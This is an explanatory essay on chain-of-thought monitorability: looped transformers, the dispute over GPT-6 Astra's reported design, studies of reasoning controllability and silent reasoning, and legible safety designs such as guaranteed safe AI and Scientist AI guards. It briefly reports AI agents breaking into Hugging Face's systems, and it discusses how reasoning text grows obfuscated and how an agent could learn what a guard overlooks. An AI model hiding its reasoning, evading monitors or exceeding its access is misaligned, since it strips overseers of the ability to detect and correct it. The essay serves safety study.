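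Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. On hard tasks, the model needs to write out its reasoning because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger for safety because it doesn't depend on the model's tendencies. They don't regard the text as a complete record, and they recommend monitoring it alongside other methods.

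Korbak and colleagues call the property fragile because it is a by-product of how developers currently build and train models. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful results, does not reward it for keeping its reasoning understandable. Training that rewards nicer-looking reasoning can change the text without changing the behaviour behind it. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning in activations. They therefore ask developers to consider how their training and architecture choices affect monitorability.

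Later work supports both halves of the argument. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. OpenAI has also said that reading the chain of thought helped it catch misbehaviour while training a model. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that the text can become less informative even when training judges only the final output. Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports a similar effect in a small experimental run that did put pressure on the reasoning text.

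### How a looped transformer works

One architectural change that could reduce the need to write is the *looped transformer*, also called *recurrent depth*. In a typical design, the model produces each token in four stages:

1. The first few layers process the current token's vector as usual.
2. A block of middle layers updates the vector.
3. The program feeds the updated vector back into the start of the same block, which updates it again with the same weights. This can happen several times.
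4. The last layers turn the final vector into scores for the next token, and the model writes one.

With P layers outside the block, B layers inside it and r passes, the depth per token is

depth = P + r · B

A model that has 20 layers outside the looped block and runs the block's 40 layers twice is 100 layers deep but stores the weights of only 60. Looping saves storage but not computation, because the model still does the arithmetic of all 100 layers.

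In the squaring task, suppose that one pass through the block is enough for three steps. More passes then leave fewer numbers to write:

| Passes per token | Steps per token | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 101, 26, 901 |
| 2 | 6 | 26, 901 |
| 3 | 9 | 901 |

With three passes, all eight intermediate results stay in the activations. The answer is still right, but a reader can no longer check how the model reached it.

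Looping matters because it lets developers add depth without adding weights. Sharing weights doesn't itself make reasoning harder to read, since an ordinary model with 100 separate layers would have the same depth as the looped one. Looping also falls short of what researchers call *neuralese*, in which a model carries out long reasoning in a form that people can't read, because a looped transformer still has to write a token after a fixed or limited number of passes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,000. A model that passed such vectors from one position to the next instead of tokens would no longer have this bottleneck.

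The idea dates back to at least 2018, when the Universal Transformer looped its layers. That model did worse than a standard transformer in Google's 2021 comparison, but interest has since returned. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese translation on Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, lists the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, ByteDance's Ouro and Google's Mixture-of-Recursions among the recent examples.

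### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was just as alarmed. In *Red Alert*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) connected the report with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. OpenAI had acknowledged that better monitoring might have prevented the incident, and Marcus objected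 that it was now exploring techniques that could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He wanted to avoid a race towards unmonitorable models set off by confused reporting. He added that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki was in an awkward position. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep chains of thought monitorable.

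Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to the same statement. Some coverage went further than this evidence allows. For example, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) stated as fact that Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from neuralese. GPT-4 could do little in one step, and Astra, at most twice as deep, would still have to write out much of a long calculation. But depth only limits how many operations a model can do in sequence. A better-trained network could fit more useful reasoning into the same number of layers than GPT-4 did.

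In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) concluded that looping is not why Astra's chains of thought are shorter. He thinks a stronger model writes out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within OpenAI's previous family of models, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody therefore called Sol less interpretable. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's documentation that the model's reasoning has become less monitorable, but according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Raschka's article, no evidence ties this to looping.

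Other critics were more concerned about the precedent than about how much of Astra's reasoning is hidden, so a reassuring figure for one model does not answer their objection. They held that no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because the first to do so weakens the norm for everyone.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). It examined four stages of development: the first training on large amounts of text, the architecture, reinforcement learning, and the use of data generated by other models. As proxies for monitorability, it measured how much a model can do without any written reasoning and how well it can control the form of its reasoning text (*controllability*).

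The proxies correspond to the two reasons the text is informative. A model that can solve a task without writing out its reasoning has less need to do so, and a model with more control over its text is less bound by habit in what it writes.

| Change in development | Effect that the study reports |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after the first training | More capability without written reasoning |
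| Some changes of architecture | More capability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the reasoning text |
| Data generated by models | Can increase control over the reasoning text |

*Perplexity* is another way to express the loss of a language model. If L is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. When the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.0. One plausible reason for the link with silent reasoning is that people often leave out steps when they write. To predict the conclusion, a model has to work out the missing steps before it produces the next token.

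The result on reinforcement learning is less reassuring than OpenAI's finding in March. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) introduced more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then kept failing. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning reduced compliance. In one open model with seven billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

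The two findings can both be true, since the November study shows only that reinforcement learning *can* increase control, and the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. But the March result does not always hold, and OpenAI warned at the time that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

Wang and colleagues call their proxies imperfect. A model that can follow a harmless instruction about style may not be able to mislead an overseer, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. They still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

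### Perplexity and silent work

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post of 5 December by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), develops the first of these findings. It collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural changes can add to this. Draganover asks every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning.

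Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports some of the post's figures. Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI, so these figures need checking against the original post. By its account, an internal OpenAI model can silently complete tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and the trend points to hour-long tasks in 2027. Astra reportedly scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark. OpenAI's own line includes Astra, which makes Astra look closer to the trend.

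If those figures are correct, perplexity alone does not explain what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. That would fit the reports of a looped design and weaken the view that the architecture made no difference. It would not prove that the architecture was responsible, because Astra's training may also differ from that of its predecessors.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar overall conclusion from pre-release model tests by AISI, a government institute. It reports that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. This conclusion covers monitoring models' actions as well as their reasoning text.

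### Losing legibility without choosing to

The limit on depth, like the symmetry of an equivariant layer, holds whatever the weights are. No amount of training lets a model take more successive steps per token than its layers allow. But the limit guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens, not that those tokens will be readable. Models learn to reason in plain language during training, and a loss on the final answer does nothing to preserve this, just as nothing restricted the "find" module in earlier networks to finding things.

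Developers can weaken both supports without intending to make a model opaque. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki describes better prediction of text as the main source of progress in AI, and proposes that developers compare their models' perplexities as a basis for shared safety standards. According to OpenAI's findings, lowering perplexity also moves reasoning out of the text. A looped design, if Astra has one, would be attractive because it gets more out of a smaller model, and the loss of readable reasoning would be a side effect.

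Other useful changes may also reduce how much of its reasoning a model writes out. DeepSeek's lookup tables do some of the work of a model's early layers, which leaves more layers free for reasoning before the next token, although nobody has tested whether models with these tables write less. Training can also move a procedure from the text into the activations. This happened in small transformers that learned to multiply while researchers gradually deleted the written steps.

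This loss differs from that of capsules or neural arithmetic units, which failed to help at scale. Written reasoning helped so much that it became standard, but developers adopted it for its performance, and its legibility was a side effect. That legibility is likely to remain only as long as writing is the best way to get the performance, unless developers decide to accept some sacrifice to keep it.

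### What could keep reasoning in text

A model that can do 25 minutes' worth of human work without writing anything down still has to write during a longer task, and developers increasingly use models as agents on long tasks. If tasks keep getting longer as models improve, overseers will have text to read. But the part they most need to see, such as a decision to exceed instructions, may take so few steps that the model doesn't need to write it down.

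Developers can also pay to run a smaller model that reasons at greater length. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. A developer who values legibility might accept a fixed extra cost, but no one has shown that the cost stays fixed as models improve.

Further training may be able to restore some of the monitorability that training removes. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about that output. The reward requires neither labels nor a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested the stage on three models whose reasoning text had become less informative in different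 ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. This training can make a model's reasoning text more informative, but it can't make written reasoning necessary for a model that is deep enough to reason without it.

The last reply is that developers could agree to preserve readable reasoning even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it does not train its frontier models directly on the content of their chains of thought. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results. Some legal scholars want more than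 voluntary norms. O'Keefe and Winter, for example, argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for greater capability.

Any such agreement depends on developers being able to see whether the others are keeping it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for them to publish: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how well monitors can use it to detect problems, and how much it adds to other monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had published all four.

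## Whether the record predicts failure for legible and modular safety designs

Written reasoning spread because it made models more capable. Concept layers, sparse weights and removable modules usually make a model somewhat worse or more expensive, and a pessimist can use the history of capsules and neural arithmetic units to argue that they have no future:

1. As compute grew, networks with built-in structure lost to generic ones.
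2. Legible and modular safety designs are networks with built-in structure, so they will lose too.
3. Developers adopt whatever is most capable.
4. Frontier developers will therefore not use these designs.

Each step is true of some designs and false of others, so the argument is much stronger against some proposals than against others.

### Which designs lost, and by what standard

Capsules and arithmetic units lost, but mixtures of experts, DeepSeek's lookup tables and equivariant networks for molecules also have built-in structure, and they outperformed more generic designs. The failures that people remember are a biased sample, because people stop thinking of structure as built in once it succeeds and becomes standard. Convolution and attention began as ideas about how to process pictures and sentences, and are now part of the standard networks that new designs have to beat. But researchers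 also rarely publish designs that failed at the first attempt, so the true failure rate could be higher than the literature suggests, and nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

Most other new architectures fail too. In the 2026 study at Tencent, only two of 19 changes clearly improved the transformer. If structured designs succeed about as rarely, their failures are weak evidence against structure.

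The result also depends on what counts as failure. Capsules and arithmetic units were supposed to outperform generic networks, so merely matching them would have been a disappointment. A safety design offers legibility or control, so it only has to keep the loss in performance acceptable. If success means outperforming the baseline, 17 of the 19 changes at Tencent failed. But only five were clearly worse than the baseline, so the other 14 either helped or did too little harm to detect. Most of these changes were small, and a layer of named concepts interferes with a network far more than a new non-linear function does. Even so, the fact that structured designs rarely outperform generic ones does not imply that they perform much worse.

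### Whether today's designs repeat the old mistakes

Among current safety designs, gradient routing fixes in advance only where a subject is stored, while a concept layer fixes what each named unit stands for. Earlier failures are a much worse sign for concept layers than for gradient routing, because capsules and neural modules also had intended meanings that training did not preserve.

Defenders of concept layers can reply that the older designs lacked labels. Andreas and colleagues trained their modules only on final answers, and the inventors of capsules hoped that part detectors would form without part labels. Large models can now supply what was missing. A language model wrote the labels for Steerling-8B, and a pretrained vision network provided the features that made slots work on photographs. Labels do help, and they were part of the reason the "find" module of Subramanian and colleagues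 came closer to doing what its name says.

Even then, the module was far from perfect. A labeller can only label what it recognises, so a deceptive plan of a kind nobody has described will have no label, however capable the labelling model is. Labels also do not prevent leakage.

A design can therefore keep its performance but lose its legibility, as the modular network of Subramanian and colleagues did without the extra labels. The pessimist's argument covers only the loss of performance. Losing legibility may be worse for safety, because an overseer who trusts a mislabelled part is worse off than one who knows the model is opaque.

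### Whether legibility has to cost anything

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption that a model people can understand must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, but a program that searches for short lists of rules found three rules that were about as accurate, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences.

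Rudin also has a general reason to expect such results. For many data sets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. However, training may not find a good solution even when one exists. The NALU, for example, could represent exact multiplication but almost never learned it.

The argument is most convincing for tables whose columns already mean something, such as a defendant's age. A language model receives tokens, and it has to store so much knowledge that even a perfectly organised version would be too long for anyone to read in full. Rudin's group has had some success with pictures, which are just as raw as tokens, by building networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. But classifying birds takes far less knowledge than continuing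 any text on the internet, so these results don't show how much performance a language model would lose if it were built to be interpretable.

Many researchers would rather explain a model after training than redesign its architecture. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on finding the components responsible for a behaviour and then changing them. A tool such as a sparse autoencoder attaches to a finished model, so the model itself loses no performance and developers don't have to agree on an architecture first.

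Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. That is true, but a partly wrong explanation can still be good enough to locate a component and correct a fault. The greater risk for oversight is that nobody knows in advance which parts of the explanation are wrong. Even Zhang and colleagues, who are optimistic about these methods, describe how language models reach decisions as largely opaque. Explaining a model after training requires little sacrifice from the developer but doesn't guarantee legibility, whereas a legible design requires a known sacrifice for a guarantee that training may break.

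### Turning extra compute into delay

If a design does need more compute, the extra amount can be converted into time. Suppose frontier training compute grows g-fold a year, and a legible design needs k times as much compute as a generic one to reach the same capability. When a generic model trained with C operations appears, the legible one would need k · C. Frontier budgets will reach that level after t years, where gᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

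t = ln k / ln g

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides a current value for g. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Compute needed, relative to a generic model | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 13 days | 11 days | 10 days |
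| 2 times | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

The top row is close to the compute multiplier for gradient routing in the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and the bottom two rows are the ends of the estimated range for weight-sparse transformers. Steerling-8B has no row because its developers did not train a matching model without the concept layer. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so a design that needs a thousand times the compute is delayed about ten times as long as one that needs twice the compute.

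Growth in training compute may slow, which would lengthen every delay in the table. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. The leading laboratories have also been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. Epoch AI notes that once they hold a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a design that needs ten times the compute would be 2.5 years behind instead of 1.4.

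Better algorithms shorten the delay if they help both designs equally. If compute grew fivefold a year and better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given capability, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and a design that needed ten times as much compute would be delayed by one year. But better algorithms may help the standard transformer more, because developers tune their improvements for it.

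The calculation also assumes that someone with a frontier budget builds the legible model. A company with a hundredth of that budget and a design that costs twice as much would be ln 200 / ln 5, or 3.3, years behind, mostly because of its smaller budget.

All of this requires k to be a fixed offset. If the cost grows with scale, k has no single value. Suppose it follows

k = k₀ · (C / C₀)^a

where C₀ is the compute of today's largest training runs, k₀ is the extra cost at that size, and a says how fast the cost grows. After s years, generic models at the frontier use C₀ · gˢ operations, and a legible model of equal capability arrives later by

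t = ln k₀ / ln g + a · s

The delay now grows by *a* years every year. In the made-up comparison of scaling laws with exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, *a* is 0.05/0.04 − 1 = 0.25, so the structured design would fall another three months behind each year. A design that stops improving, as capsule networks did on photographs when researchers added layers, never catches up.

The value of *a* therefore matters more in the long run than the extra compute needed at any one model size, and nobody has measured it well for concept layers or weight sparsity. A legible model that needs twice the compute today will stay five months behind if *a* is zero, but will be almost three years behind after ten years if *a* is 0.25.

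### What developers will pay for

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models from human feedback, has long argued that safe methods have to stay competitive. *Directions and Desiderata for AI Alignment* (2017) lists this as a requirement alongside security and the ability to scale. If safe systems are much less efficient, developers who don't use them gain an advantage, and safety depends on every developer choosing to forgo it. Christiano later called what developers give up by choosing a safe system the *alignment tax*. Researchers can try to lower the tax or make developers more willing to accept it.

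An 11-day delay would probably satisfy this requirement, but a four-year delay would not. Even a modest-looking delay between these extremes may be harmful under competition, because a company that is five months behind may lose customers whose payments would have funded its next model. Beyond training, a model that needs twice as much compute per token costs twice as much to run for as long as people use it, and a larger training budget does not reduce that expense.

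Still, developers do not always adopt whatever is most capable. OpenAI's stated policy, for example, is not to train directly on chains of thought. But such voluntary restraint is fragile, as critics of Astra's reported looped design warned.

A law or an agreement could impose the same safety burden on every developer, so that none would fall behind by accepting it. Some of the people who would have to comply want something similar. In a 2026 statement, staff at the main Western laboratories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the statement in a newsletter.

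This shows that adoption can depend on more than capability, but the statement does not commit anyone to a legible architecture. A rule requiring one would also need a test of legibility that developers could not pass with misleading labels. Existing measures do not meet that standard. For example, Steerling-8B's main score can be high even when the named concepts explain nothing.

Legible models could also be useful behind the frontier. A court or a hospital might prefer a model with the capability of two years ago if it could check the model's reasons. But the pessimist's conclusion is about frontier models, which worry safety researchers most, so success elsewhere would answer only part of their concern.

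### Cognitive emulation

Concept layers and gradient routing keep most of the transformer. Some safety researchers want to replace much more of current practice, which makes the record of structured designs even more relevant to their proposals.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London start-up Conjecture, proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding why. It wanted developers to keep this to a minimum and mark what remained, as the programming language Rust requires programmers to mark unsafe code. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) says developers should divide human reasoning into explicit steps and use the most specific module that can do each one. They should also use language models sparingly, keep a person involved, and avoid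 training the whole system end to end. A system for checking insurance claims, for instance, might use a small model to extract the date of an accident, ordinary code to compare it with the dates of the policy, and another model to draft the reply.

The company acknowledged that it expected a slower route to general AI. In a footnote, it compared the two routes to chess programs. Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. The approach depended on people being willing to accept less capable systems because they could predict what those systems would do.

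Some commenters on the forum LessWrong saw a similar problem with *Cognitive Emulation*. One thought the plan resembled the AI people tried to build before deep learning. Another asked whether the plan could gain ground without laws against end-to-end systems. A third pointed out that a system with many parts is not automatically easier to interpret, and that somebody has to show that a particular design is. One reader was more hopeful and recalled that a rival team joined the race to sequence the human genome about seven years late, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time.

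Of the earlier failures, neural module networks most resemble cognitive emulation, since they also divided a task into steps that a person could name. Conjecture required that its modules not "leak", meaning that a step should do nothing its description leaves out. Neural modules broke this rule when the "count" module took over the work of the "find" module. Conjecture's remedy is to avoid end-to-end training, so that no gradient pushes one module to do another's job and developers can test each module separately. But developers would also lose the method that lets a generic network discover steps nobody thought of, so the remedy is likely to increase the loss of capability.

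Conjecture built little of its plan for cognitive emulation. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) complains that AI developers can gain capability without gaining understanding, just by adding data and compute, which is Sutton's bitter lesson presented as a danger. The roadmap puts cognitive emulation last of five phases, after new infrastructure and a new kind of programming language. Conjecture released a tool called Tactics, and in December 2024 it published guides to building a text-based game and a small web app with it. In March 2026, Connor Leahy, who had led the company, announced that the project was drawing to a close. These demonstrations were too small to compare with end-to-end systems, so cognitive emulation is untested and doesn't count as a design that failed to scale.

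### Guaranteed safe AI

A second group wants mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within set limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is right.

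One kind of proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every state of the world model. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state)

Under these conditions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. If a power grid run by a controller starts in a state where V is 0.001, the probability of a blackout ever happening is at most one in a thousand. A neural network can search for a suitable V, and a much simpler program can check it. Nobody needs to understand the controller, because the bound covers whatever it does in the model.

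Such a guarantee resembles an equivariant layer more than a concept layer, since it does not depend on training going well. The world model can still fail because, like a list of concepts, it can be incomplete. If a model of a power grid leaves out cyberattacks, the proof remains valid but a cyberattack can still cause a blackout. Writing down a model of a power grid is hard but possible. Nobody knows how to write one for everything a general assistant might do, and trying to would resemble the hand-building of knowledge that Sutton thinks always loses.

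Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has made the largest attempt to build this, a £59 million programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's founders wanted to show that frontier AI could be useful behind a "gatekeeper" that lets only verified outputs through, and to win international support for deploying powerful AI only this way.

The programme has since abandoned two parts of this plan. It had set aside £18 million to adapt machine-learning systems to the new tools, but ARIA moved that money to the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the adaptation work had lost much of its value because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary skills. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Ammann, adds that timely international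 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA says it cancelled the part of the programme meant to produce a general-purpose workflow.

This is some of the best recent evidence for the pessimist's argument. Before it had chosen a team to build its specialised models, a well-funded safety programme concluded that generic models would overtake them. It also found that it could not count on an agreement to protect its approach from competition.

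The surviving work is more modest and has a better precedent. By May 2026, the programme had fully funded work on an open-source toolkit that AI agents would use to write software along with proofs of its correctness. Ammann wants to redesign the underlying databases and proof checkers so that many agents can work in parallel while people review mainly the specifications and assumptions. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. An early project on medicine supply chains included interviews with more than 80 professionals and produced a library of mathematical models.

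This arrangement works like a language model with a calculator. The generic network does the open-ended work, and a small exact program checks the part that people can specify. Better models make such tools more useful, not obsolete. A verified firewall is safer whether a person or a model wrote it, but proving the firewall correct doesn't make the model that wrote it any less opaque.

### Scientist AI

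In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories to explain the observed data, and a second would use those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their outputs, so that the system could report uncertainty instead of committing to one theory.

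Such a system could guard an ordinary AI agent without changing the agent's architecture. Before the agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a set limit. If the guard needs as much training as the agent, training both takes twice the compute, a delay of about five months at the current rate of compute growth.

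The proposal fixes the training objective and the form of the answers but specifies less of the network's layout, so developers could use large generic networks for both components. It is therefore less likely than capsules to fall behind as compute grows. Its problem is closer to that of neural arithmetic units. Probability theory determines the right answer for a given set of theories and data, just as arithmetic determines a product, but training has to find a network that computes it, and training the NALU usually failed to do this. Bengio and colleagues expect the network's approximation of the right answer to improve with more compute.

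Small errors by the guard could matter a great deal. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 would get about ten approved, and an agent that learned what the guard overlooks would get more. Serious harm is rare, so developers would have few real cases for checking whether a stated probability of one in a million is right. If the theories are written in words, they raise the same doubt as named concepts, because a network might use a sentence to encode something other than its plain meaning.

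Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for an AI that has no goals of its own, watches other models and blocks them when necessary. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, so it can show that the design makes sense before anyone has trained it at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers in Montreal were still building the honest AI. Until they test it against a capable agent that is trying to get harmful actions approved, the record of earlier designs gives more reason to worry about the guard's accuracy than about its cost.
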